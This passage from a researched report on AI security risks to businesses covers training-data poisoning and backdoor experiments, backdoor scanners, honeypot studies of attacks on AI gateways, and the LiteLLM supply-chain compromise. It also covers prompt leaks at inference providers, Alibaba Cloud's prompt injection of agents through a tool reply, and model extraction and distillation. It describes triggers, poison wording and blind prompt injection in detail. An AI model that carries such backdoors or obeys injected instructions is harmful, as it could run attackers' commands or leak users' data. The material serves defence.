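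Human review is slower and needs a clear purpose. Haider thinks staff can't reliably spot deepfakes by eye, so he recommends giving them a short list of things to check, with options such as asking for a new video from another device or calling an independently verified phone number. In the bank example, the two checks would refuse 396 applicants, including 98 impostors. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 33 hours.

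The bank could save time by reviewing only the decisions that would be expensive to get wrong, such as a first large withdrawal from a new account. It could also keep limits on new accounts low until that review. Attackers can respond by staying below the threshold for review. Hwang and colleagues describe employees who ask merchants to split one expense into several invoices to do this. A company can catch them by adding up related payments, but this will also flag some suppliers who split their invoices for legitimate reasons.

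A classifier that uses numbers or behaviour instead of language isn't vulnerable to written instructions to approve something. Attackers can still evade it, as they did the pump company's fraud score, so it works best when its features are hard to fake. In China, for example, a shell company that only sells invoices reports plenty of sales but almost no purchases, and the tax authorities' software can flag that pattern even if the owner's face passed verification. But the pattern takes time to appear. Hwang and colleagues note that by then investigators often cannot reach the company because its contact details are false, so they turn to the businesses that received its invoices.

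## The 250-document experiment: poisoning a model through its training data

Evasion deceives a model one input at a time, but an attacker who gets text into a model's training data can change the model itself and the answers that every later customer receives. In October 2025, researchers from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden fault, at every model size they tried. The fault was only a nuisance. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show that an outsider could.

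### How outsiders' text gets into training

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some poisoning changes a model's answers on a whole subject, for instance by making it favour one valve maker. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears. The poison ends up in the model's weights, so users cannot delete it as they can a planted memory.

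In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from web text. Anthropic points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so almost anyone can add to it.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, lets other people poison a model. If the pump company fine-tuned a model on past bids and its buyers' decisions, suppliers would have written much of the training data. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates another business risk, a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. Recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, learn from what people click and buy, so anyone who opens an account can add to their training data.

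### What the researchers did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean text. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and ran every combination three times to allow for chance.

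Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability pᵢ, then

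perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on models of every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

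### Why a constant number matters

Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The 250 poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total, which is a far smaller share.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
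|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the size of the training set would protect large models. For a hypothetical model that reads 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 9 million documents of this length. If 250 documents are always enough, a bigger training set doesn't add to the attacker's work, and it offers more places to hide the documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

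Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether the poisoned share was 0.1% or 5%. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so a company cannot count on a large set of good examples to offset a few bad ones. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and they warn that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied this route less.

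The constant number of documents applies to planting a specific behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models general loss of quality as a power of the share of training text that is corrupted. Someone who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore probably need more corrupted text for a bigger training set.

### Getting 250 documents into a training set

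Anthropic argues that getting any chosen text through the developer's collection and filtering is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would use one particular web page could simply make that page longer.

Earlier research looked at poisoning training data by buying expired web addresses that public datasets still point to, or by editing Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments to avoid disrupting real sites.

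They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for repetitive, non-English or low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that trying to plant a comment on a random page gets it into the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, though only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments.

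Automated commenting software could manage that, but the estimate is rough. Graf and colleagues used one public set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones. They also couldn't see which sites block bots. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as claims that one brand is better than another. Rewriting would probably have stopped the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but a marketer's false claims about a valve would be more likely to survive.

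### Does the poison survive further training?

Souly and colleagues tested most of their models straight after pretraining, before the training that turns a model into an assistant, which might remove a backdoor. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. The models were also small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

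Graf and colleagues tested a more commercial kind of attack. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short exchanges favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. When these exchanges made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model leaned towards the favoured name in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

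In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for a backdoor in an agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them further into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". When an agent encountered such a path, it was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's website.

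The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. By that measure, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model and 92.7% with the largest. This kind of trigger is particularly worrying for businesses because an attacker could pick a name that appears on the target's computers and would not have to send the agent anything.

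The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. The 92.7% figure came from ordinary technical documents that stated the rule, such as a note about a routine repair, while sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger produced only 3.2%. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

The brand-preference studies and the agent studies may be compatible. Many examples in clean fine-tuning can correct a general preference, but if the attacker's trigger never appears in those examples, they don't correct the model's response to it. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways, including how they measured success.

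Hu and colleagues' 0.1% share of poison amounted to about 500,000 documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. When they cut this to 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That test used a single training run, and its trigger was a rare string of symbols, which was much less effective than the file path even with all 500,000 documents. Still, ten times as many documents as in the 2025 experiment had only a small effect, so 250 may not be enough for every backdoor.

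### Pushing a product up the rankings

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer type of recommender that works like a language model. It gives each product a short code, reads a shopper's history as a series of codes and writes the code of the product to suggest next. The researchers, some of whom work at Meta, wanted the recommender to suggest an obscure product to people who had just viewed or bought a popular one. They chose the triggers from the 20 most popular products and the targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue.

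The researchers added fake customer histories that each ended with the trigger followed by the target. To choose the earlier items in each history, they queried the recommender for products that it suggested often and that already tended to lead to the trigger. They then trained the recommender on the real and fake histories together.

The table shows how much more often the target appeared, in percentage points, for test histories that ended with the trigger.

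| Dataset | Fake share of histories | Increase in top 3 | Increase in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 28.8 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 16.6 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 17.8 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 21.0 | 23.0 |

In one example, a shopper's history ended with a digital caliper. The clean recommender did not include a particular metal clamp in its top 50 suggestions. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the histories, the recommender ranked the clamp first. This example is hand-picked, but the averages in the table are also large.

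The link to the trigger accounted for most of the attack's effect. Random fake histories that ended with the target but left out the trigger raised the target's top-ten appearances by at most 1.3 points. The attack is also hard to notice because its narrow focus left recommendations for other shoppers about as good as before. A standard fraud detector, set to flag 1% of real customers by mistake, caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, which is hardly better than picking accounts at random.

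The researchers used public datasets, each with fewer than 40,000 training interactions, and did not attack a working shop. If a shop had a million real customer histories, an attacker would need to add about 5,000 fake ones to reach 0.5%. A smaller number might do if recommenders can also be poisoned with a constant number of examples regardless of dataset size, but the experiment does not establish that. The attacker must also be able to query the recommender with invented histories, which many shops may not allow.

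### Looking for a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built at Microsoft to find backdoors when the trigger and its effect are unknown. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its trigger in these outputs, so the scanner picks out recurring strings and tries them in front of ordinary questions.

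A real trigger has measurable effects. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes less random and very different from the usual answer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a fragment of the trigger often sets off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole phrase.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. It also found 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code, although one of the triggers it recovered did not resemble the real one. In the cases it missed, the trigger either did not stand out among the leaked strings or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

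The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a website that hosts thousands of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

The scanner also needs the model's files. A company that downloads an open model can run the scanner itself, but the pump company rents its model and would have to rely on the provider to run it. All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning, so the results do not show how well the scanner would find one planted in pretraining, as in the 250-document experiment.

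Triggers without a fixed phrase are harder to find. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input. With 90 poisoned examples, it worked 91% of the time on average, and it had no suspicious word for a scanner to recover. Other triggers depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

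Partial clues may still help an investigator know roughly where to look, even without proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that drops its safety rules when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which is close to the real trigger, but none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor.

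A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple classifier monitored a model's internal activity. It scored triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although its training examples had not included the trigger. Matsuoka notes that this is a different problem from finding the trigger. A provider could use such a classifier to block a bad answer without knowing what had caused it. Researchers had backdoored this model on purpose, so the result may not carry over to a backdoor designed to avoid detection.

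Hu and colleagues recommend protecting agents with the same kind of outside check on actions that limits the damage from prompt injection. The check works whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command, but it would not catch a backdoor that only changes a ranking.

### Has this harmed a business?

None of these studies identifies a business harmed by poisoned training data. The closest to a real case is Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

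No victim appears in this research, but that is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. A company whose model gave one bad recommendation would have little reason to suspect the training data.

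A company that rents its model usually can't inspect the pretraining data, but it can keep records of any data it uses for fine-tuning. If the pump company saved a dated copy of each training set and noted who supplied every example, it could remove one supplier's documents, retrain the model and see whether the ranking changed.

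## Attacks on the servers and suppliers that run a company's models

Attackers can target the servers, software and suppliers that connect a company to a model, even if nobody has poisoned the model's training data. One criminal campaign in 2026 infected more than 3,400 servers, most of which appeared to be running AI software. In the documented cases, the attackers mainly wanted computing power, passwords and access keys. There is much less evidence that they changed a model's output.

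### What lies between a company and its model

A company can download an open model and run it on its own server, often with a free program called Ollama. If it rents models instead, it may connect to them through an open-source AI gateway such as LiteLLM. The gateway can send requests straight to a model's developer or to a router such as OpenRouter. The router passes them to one of many inference providers, companies that run models for others, though some forward requests to another company. Most of this software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public libraries.

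Each provider gives its customers an access key, a long password that also identifies the customer for billing. Suppose the pump company uses one provider's model to read bids and another's to draft orders. A gateway lets its developers keep all the keys in one place, where they are easier to replace and monitor, instead of putting the right key into every program that uses a model.

But someone who breaks into the gateway can take every key at once. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that a gateway may have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to its internal tools. Every prompt and answer also passes through the gateway, so an intruder could read or alter them.

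### Four decoy servers

For *OllamaDrama*, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark set up four honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors try to do. All four imitated Ollama, which requires no login by default, but none contained a model. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on the university's network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple sums.

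The decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the visitor asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| An answer from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| A change to the stored models, such as a download or deletion | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of this traffic was scanning. Nobody had a legitimate need to use the decoys, but some of the visitors were probably harmless services that catalogue everything connected to the internet. The total is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, because a single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic.

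Even the requests for answers were mostly tests, such as multiplying 7 by 8 or repeating a number. The security company GreyNoise had seen similar behaviour on its own decoys, which recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that attackers using two IP addresses sent simple questions tens of thousands of times to find out which models they could reach. They appeared to be looking for gateways that accidentally gave strangers access to paid models.

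There were far fewer clear attempts at exploitation. In 55 requests, visitors replaced a model's name with the location of a file, such as one holding passwords or cloud credentials, hoping the server would open it. Others tried to install software that uses the victim's hardware and electricity to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. In 27 requests, visitors tried to plant prompts that would make the model show its users a request for a Bitcoin donation. This would have compromised the integrity of the answers, but it would have been easy to notice.

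The researchers also found 172 system prompts that told a model to pretend to be a specific, more capable model. One possible motive is fraud, since someone who hijacked a small model could sell access to it as a better one.

The decoys had no model and could not run an attacker's code, so the study shows what people attempted but not how often they would have succeeded. It also does not show how many real servers are vulnerable. The Danish researchers cite a search engine's count of nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the VPN company Mysterium found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and says only 2% had a basic login barrier. Some of those endpoints may be test machines with nothing worth stealing.

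### What attackers do inside a gateway

Wiz, a cloud security company, spent 90 days running decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building agents. It published no totals, so its results can't be compared with the Danish ones by volume. But attackers ran programs on some of the decoys, which showed what they do after getting in.

Attackers got into the LiteLLM gateway through two flaws. The first was that part of the gateway created an unrestricted account when a login check failed, so any made-up key worked. The second was that a feature for testing connections to new tools ran any command the user supplied. Attackers supplied one that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then replied as a real tool would, so the test appeared to succeed.

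Some intruders knew the software well. LiteLLM's master key, which controls the whole gateway, was not in any file on the decoy, so they extracted it from the memory of the running program. They also checked which model the gateway was connected to. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on.

Wiz also describes "blind prompt injection" against agents. The attacker asks an agent to run a command that connects to the attacker's server. If the server receives a connection, the attacker knows that the agent obeys, even without seeing its reply. Wiz did not capture the wording of these requests, but reconstructed it from what the agents did. The successful attacks on agents installed another cryptocurrency miner.

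Criminals have probably used the second LiteLLM flaw against real servers. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that mines cryptocurrency and uses each infected server to search for more victims. The Black Lotus Labs researchers who found it say most victims appeared to be running outdated versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds of others were running a PDF converter, so the attackers were not targeting only AI software.

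According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in April 2026, and the attackers began scanning widely in May. Many owners could probably have avoided infection by updating promptly. Wiz advises companies to install fixes as soon as they appear, because attackers study the corrected code to find the flaw in the old version.

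### A poisoned update to LiteLLM

Installing updates promptly is also risky, because an attacker may have tampered with them. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. According to Desimone's *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, started with a different product.

On 19 March the group altered a component of Trivy, a popular tool that checks software for security flaws. Many developers run Trivy automatically each time they build a new version of their software. The systems that run it often hold valuable passwords because they may also publish the finished product. The altered component copied those passwords and sent them to the attackers.

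On 24 March, TeamPCP used the LiteLLM developers' credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions searched any computer that ran them for cloud credentials, access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers.

RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* compares this type of attack to swapping the bolts in a trusted supplier's warehouse, so that every product built with them has the fault. The attacker does not have to break into each company, because the companies install the compromised software themselves. In LiteLLM's case, checking the publisher would not have helped, since the malicious versions came from the developers' real account. A company that installed a malicious version has to remove it and also replace every key it could have copied.

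Desimone, who works at the software company Elastic, responded by building a tool that compares each new version of a popular package with the previous one and uses a language model to check whether the changes look malicious. Three days later it caught a compromise of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. That is impressive for an afternoon's work, but we can't tell from one success how many attacks the tool would miss. Attackers could also try to mislead it with reassuring comments, as Cloudflare's researchers did with their malware checkers.

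A company can also wait a few days before installing new versions, so that others have time to find problems. But delaying security fixes leaves known flaws open for longer. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates but examine and install urgent fixes quickly.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

A company that doesn't run its own servers has to trust its suppliers with its prompts. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, tested whether that trust was justified. In a study led by HD Moore, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained secrets created for the test, including a unique web address and the key to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened the address or used the key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

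*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts and disregard for privacy settings. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, attackers in the largest break-in took a couple of hundred cloud keys, tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that attackers searched for stored passwords, tried to activate AI models and added their own users to the accounts so that they could return.

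Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace, requests went to whichever seller offered the lowest price, and sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on logging. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, says the sellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. These sellers tried the planted passwords on Dragos's test servers.

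Zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts routinely after processing them, gave limited protection. Intruders at two of the breached providers took some prompts marked for zero retention. The promise cannot stop someone from copying a prompt as it arrives, and it may not bind the other companies that handle the request.

### Which supplier leaked?

The researchers put each secret in only one request to one provider, so any use of a secret showed which request it came from. But several companies might have handled that request, and each could read all of it, so the researchers could not tell from the secret alone where it had leaked.

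Moore used other clues to narrow this down. He sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using a secret. At one breached provider, some of the stolen prompts had been rejected before they reached a model, which suggests that the intruder was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. But the researchers mapped about 2,000 routes, and hundreds included a system they could not identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*.

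What someone did with a secret also matters, because an automated security scanner might open a web address but has no innocent reason to add users to a stranger's cloud account. The systems of one Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax said that similar activity on its own systems came from its security monitoring, which had extracted web addresses from some requests and automatically visited some of them, including addresses in zero-retention requests. It has since turned this off for the routes it identified and deleted the stored addresses. If the explanation is right, MiniMax's monitoring still kept data that customers had asked it not to keep.

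A route may leak even if nobody uses the secret sent through it, because a thief may keep a prompt without trying the secret inside, so the study cannot show what share of providers leak. Dragos believes the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since the same systems processed them, but it could observe only its own secrets.

In response, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that it removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores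 de IA por filtrar prompts* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three have disclosed incidents, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that nothing official links those disclosures to the removals.

| Company | What it says happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts | Prompts from June and July 2026 |
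| Phala | An attacker took over a server that processed requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

A customer could not have detected any of these problems from the model's answers. Dragos suggests that companies plant their own fake credentials and treat any use of them as a break-in. They can also filter real passwords out of prompts, though a password filter will not recognise a confidential bid. Buying directly from a large provider reduces the number of outside companies involved. Running a model in-house removes them all, but the company then has to secure the server itself, and the decoy studies show how quickly strangers would start testing it.

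Dragos tested whether outsiders read prompts but did not test whether they changed the answers. A company that relays prompts and answers could in principle replace one valve supplier's name with another, or use a cheaper model without telling the customer. Unit 42 warns that cut-price resellers may switch models in this way.

### Stealing access to paid models

Token jacking is the theft of paid access to a model. The "token" is an access key, not one of the units of text that providers charge for. Many providers set no limit on a customer's usage and bill later, so a thief may use a stolen key heavily before the owner notices.

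Unit 42 says many stolen keys supply "transfer stations", unofficial services that resell access to the best models at a fraction of the normal price. Many of these services advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. Their customers include ordinary developers who want cheap access or live where a model is not officially available. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, thieves connected an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Victims have little chance of getting the money back.

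Attackers have used exposed cloud keys to run AI models at the owner's expense since at least 2024. That year, the security company Permiso deliberately published one of its own keys and recorded what happened. Someone used it to run a sexual role-play chatbot, charging subscribers while Permiso paid for the model, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the first attempts to use the key came within minutes, but heavy use began about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. A company that exposes a key should therefore replace it even if it sees no sign of misuse.

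A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key, but a thief who reaches the limit can also shut down the service. Suppose the pump company limits its assistant to $10,000 a month. A thief spending $200,000 a day would reach the limit in 72 minutes, and the assistant would stop working until someone replaced the key and raised the limit.

The company can reduce both risks by giving each application its own key and limit, so that a thief who uses up one application's budget does not stop the others. Unit 42 also recommends keys that expire quickly and work only from the company's own network. Alerts about unusual spending help too, but an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to turn them off.

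Unit 42 also recommends using an AI gateway, which its parent company sells. A gateway does keep provider keys off developers' computers, where thieves often find them. But a company that uses one must protect it particularly well, because it holds all of those keys.

### When the supplier sends the instructions

In early December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, was sending his AI agent instructions it did not need. The agent was using the company's official command-line tool for routine queries about servers and billing. After about an hour, some replies contained a long block of English text instead of the usual answer, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

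The text contained a request for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the user's email address and the location of the project's code. The request also covered the agent's task, its operating instructions and a list of the tools it could use. The developer supplied none of this, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said an agent's very frequent requests had triggered a security measure meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would have used the information only for security. It promised to stop sending such messages as prompts and to use countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of abuse.

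Frequent requests do not fully explain what the developer saw, because in his later tests a single request could produce the text if it carried the official tool's exact identifying label. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or computer. He ran his tests on one machine, and another user could not reproduce the result.

If Alibaba Cloud's account is accurate, it was trying to detect abuse and did not intend to corrupt or steal anyone's AI system. It still used indirect prompt injection through a tool's reply. The developer had checked that the connection had a valid certificate, which confirmed that the reply came from Alibaba Cloud's systems but not that the instructions in it were safe to follow.

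A company can protect its agents by applying the same limits to a trusted supplier's replies as to a stranger's email. An agent that checks cloud bills, for example, does not need access to the user's email address or the project's code.

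## Copying a model by questioning it: the distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Transfer stations, which resell access to AI models at cut prices, also help people copy those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. It said they had used such resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's account, they did not break into its servers or take Claude's weights.

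Model extraction can recover a model's exact parameters, but this is practical mainly for small models, such as those that calculate credit scores. To copy a large language model, a competitor instead trains its own model to imitate the original's answers, a method researchers call distillation.

### Three queries that reveal a loan score

Suppose a lender's website tells applicants how likely they are to repay a loan. The model uses two inputs, income (x₁) and existing debt (x₂), both in tens of thousands of dollars:

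p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This kind of model, a logistic regression, turns any value of z into a probability between 0 and 1. The lender approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.5. An outsider who knows the form of the model has three unknowns to find: w₁, w₂ and b. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each exact probability therefore gives the outsider a linear equation. Three equations are enough if the three queries don't lie on a straight line.

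| Income | Debt | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0.268941 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| $10,000 | $0 | 0.377541 | −0.5 | w₁ = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |
| $0 | $10,000 | 0.141851 | −1.8 | w₂ = −1.8 + 1 = −0.8 |

The outsider can now calculate the lender's answer for any applicant.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this attack on models trained on public data. Copying a logistic model with a yes-or-no answer took one more query than the model had inputs, an average of 41. They also copied models they had set up in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for a victim's. Copying one of the Amazon models took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost 7 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. The number of queries does not depend on how much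 data the owner used for training, so a lender's decades of loan records do not make its model harder to copy.

### Rounding or hiding the probabilities

If the lender rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the three answers become 0.27, 0.38 and 0.14. For an applicant with an income of $60,000 and debts of $20,000, the outsider's copy then gives 0.597, where the original gives 0.599. If the lender rounds to one decimal place, the copy gives the same applicant 0.29, which means rejection for someone the lender would approve. The outsider can recover much of the lost precision by sending more queries and fitting the formula to all the answers.

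Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one based on verdicts alone.

The lender could instead return only "approved" or "refused". The outsider would then set the debt to zero and look for the income at which the verdict changes, halving the range with each query. Starting from a range of $0 to $100,000, the outsider needs about 14 queries to find the threshold of $20,000 to within $10. With a debt of $10,000, the outsider needs another 14 to find the new threshold of $36,000, so every extra $10,000 of debt requires another $16,000 of income. These 28 queries reveal all the lender's verdicts, but not the probabilities behind them.

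Larger models take more queries to copy this way. For simple yes-or-no models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average when the model returned no probabilities, 50 times as many as when it did. For small neural networks with roughly 1,000 parameters each, they used 108,200 queries to get a copy that agreed with the original about 99% of the time. They doubted that this would be cheaper than paying to use the model honestly.

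### Training an imitation on the answers

A large language model has billions of parameters, so nobody could realistically solve for them all in this way. In distillation, a developer sends a "teacher" model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. The student can have a completely different design, because it copies the teacher's behaviour rather than its parameters. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

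Answers are especially useful for training when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades to improve the student.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both techniques. Anthropic attributed three campaigns to specific companies with "high confidence".

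| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Clues to who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use and vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
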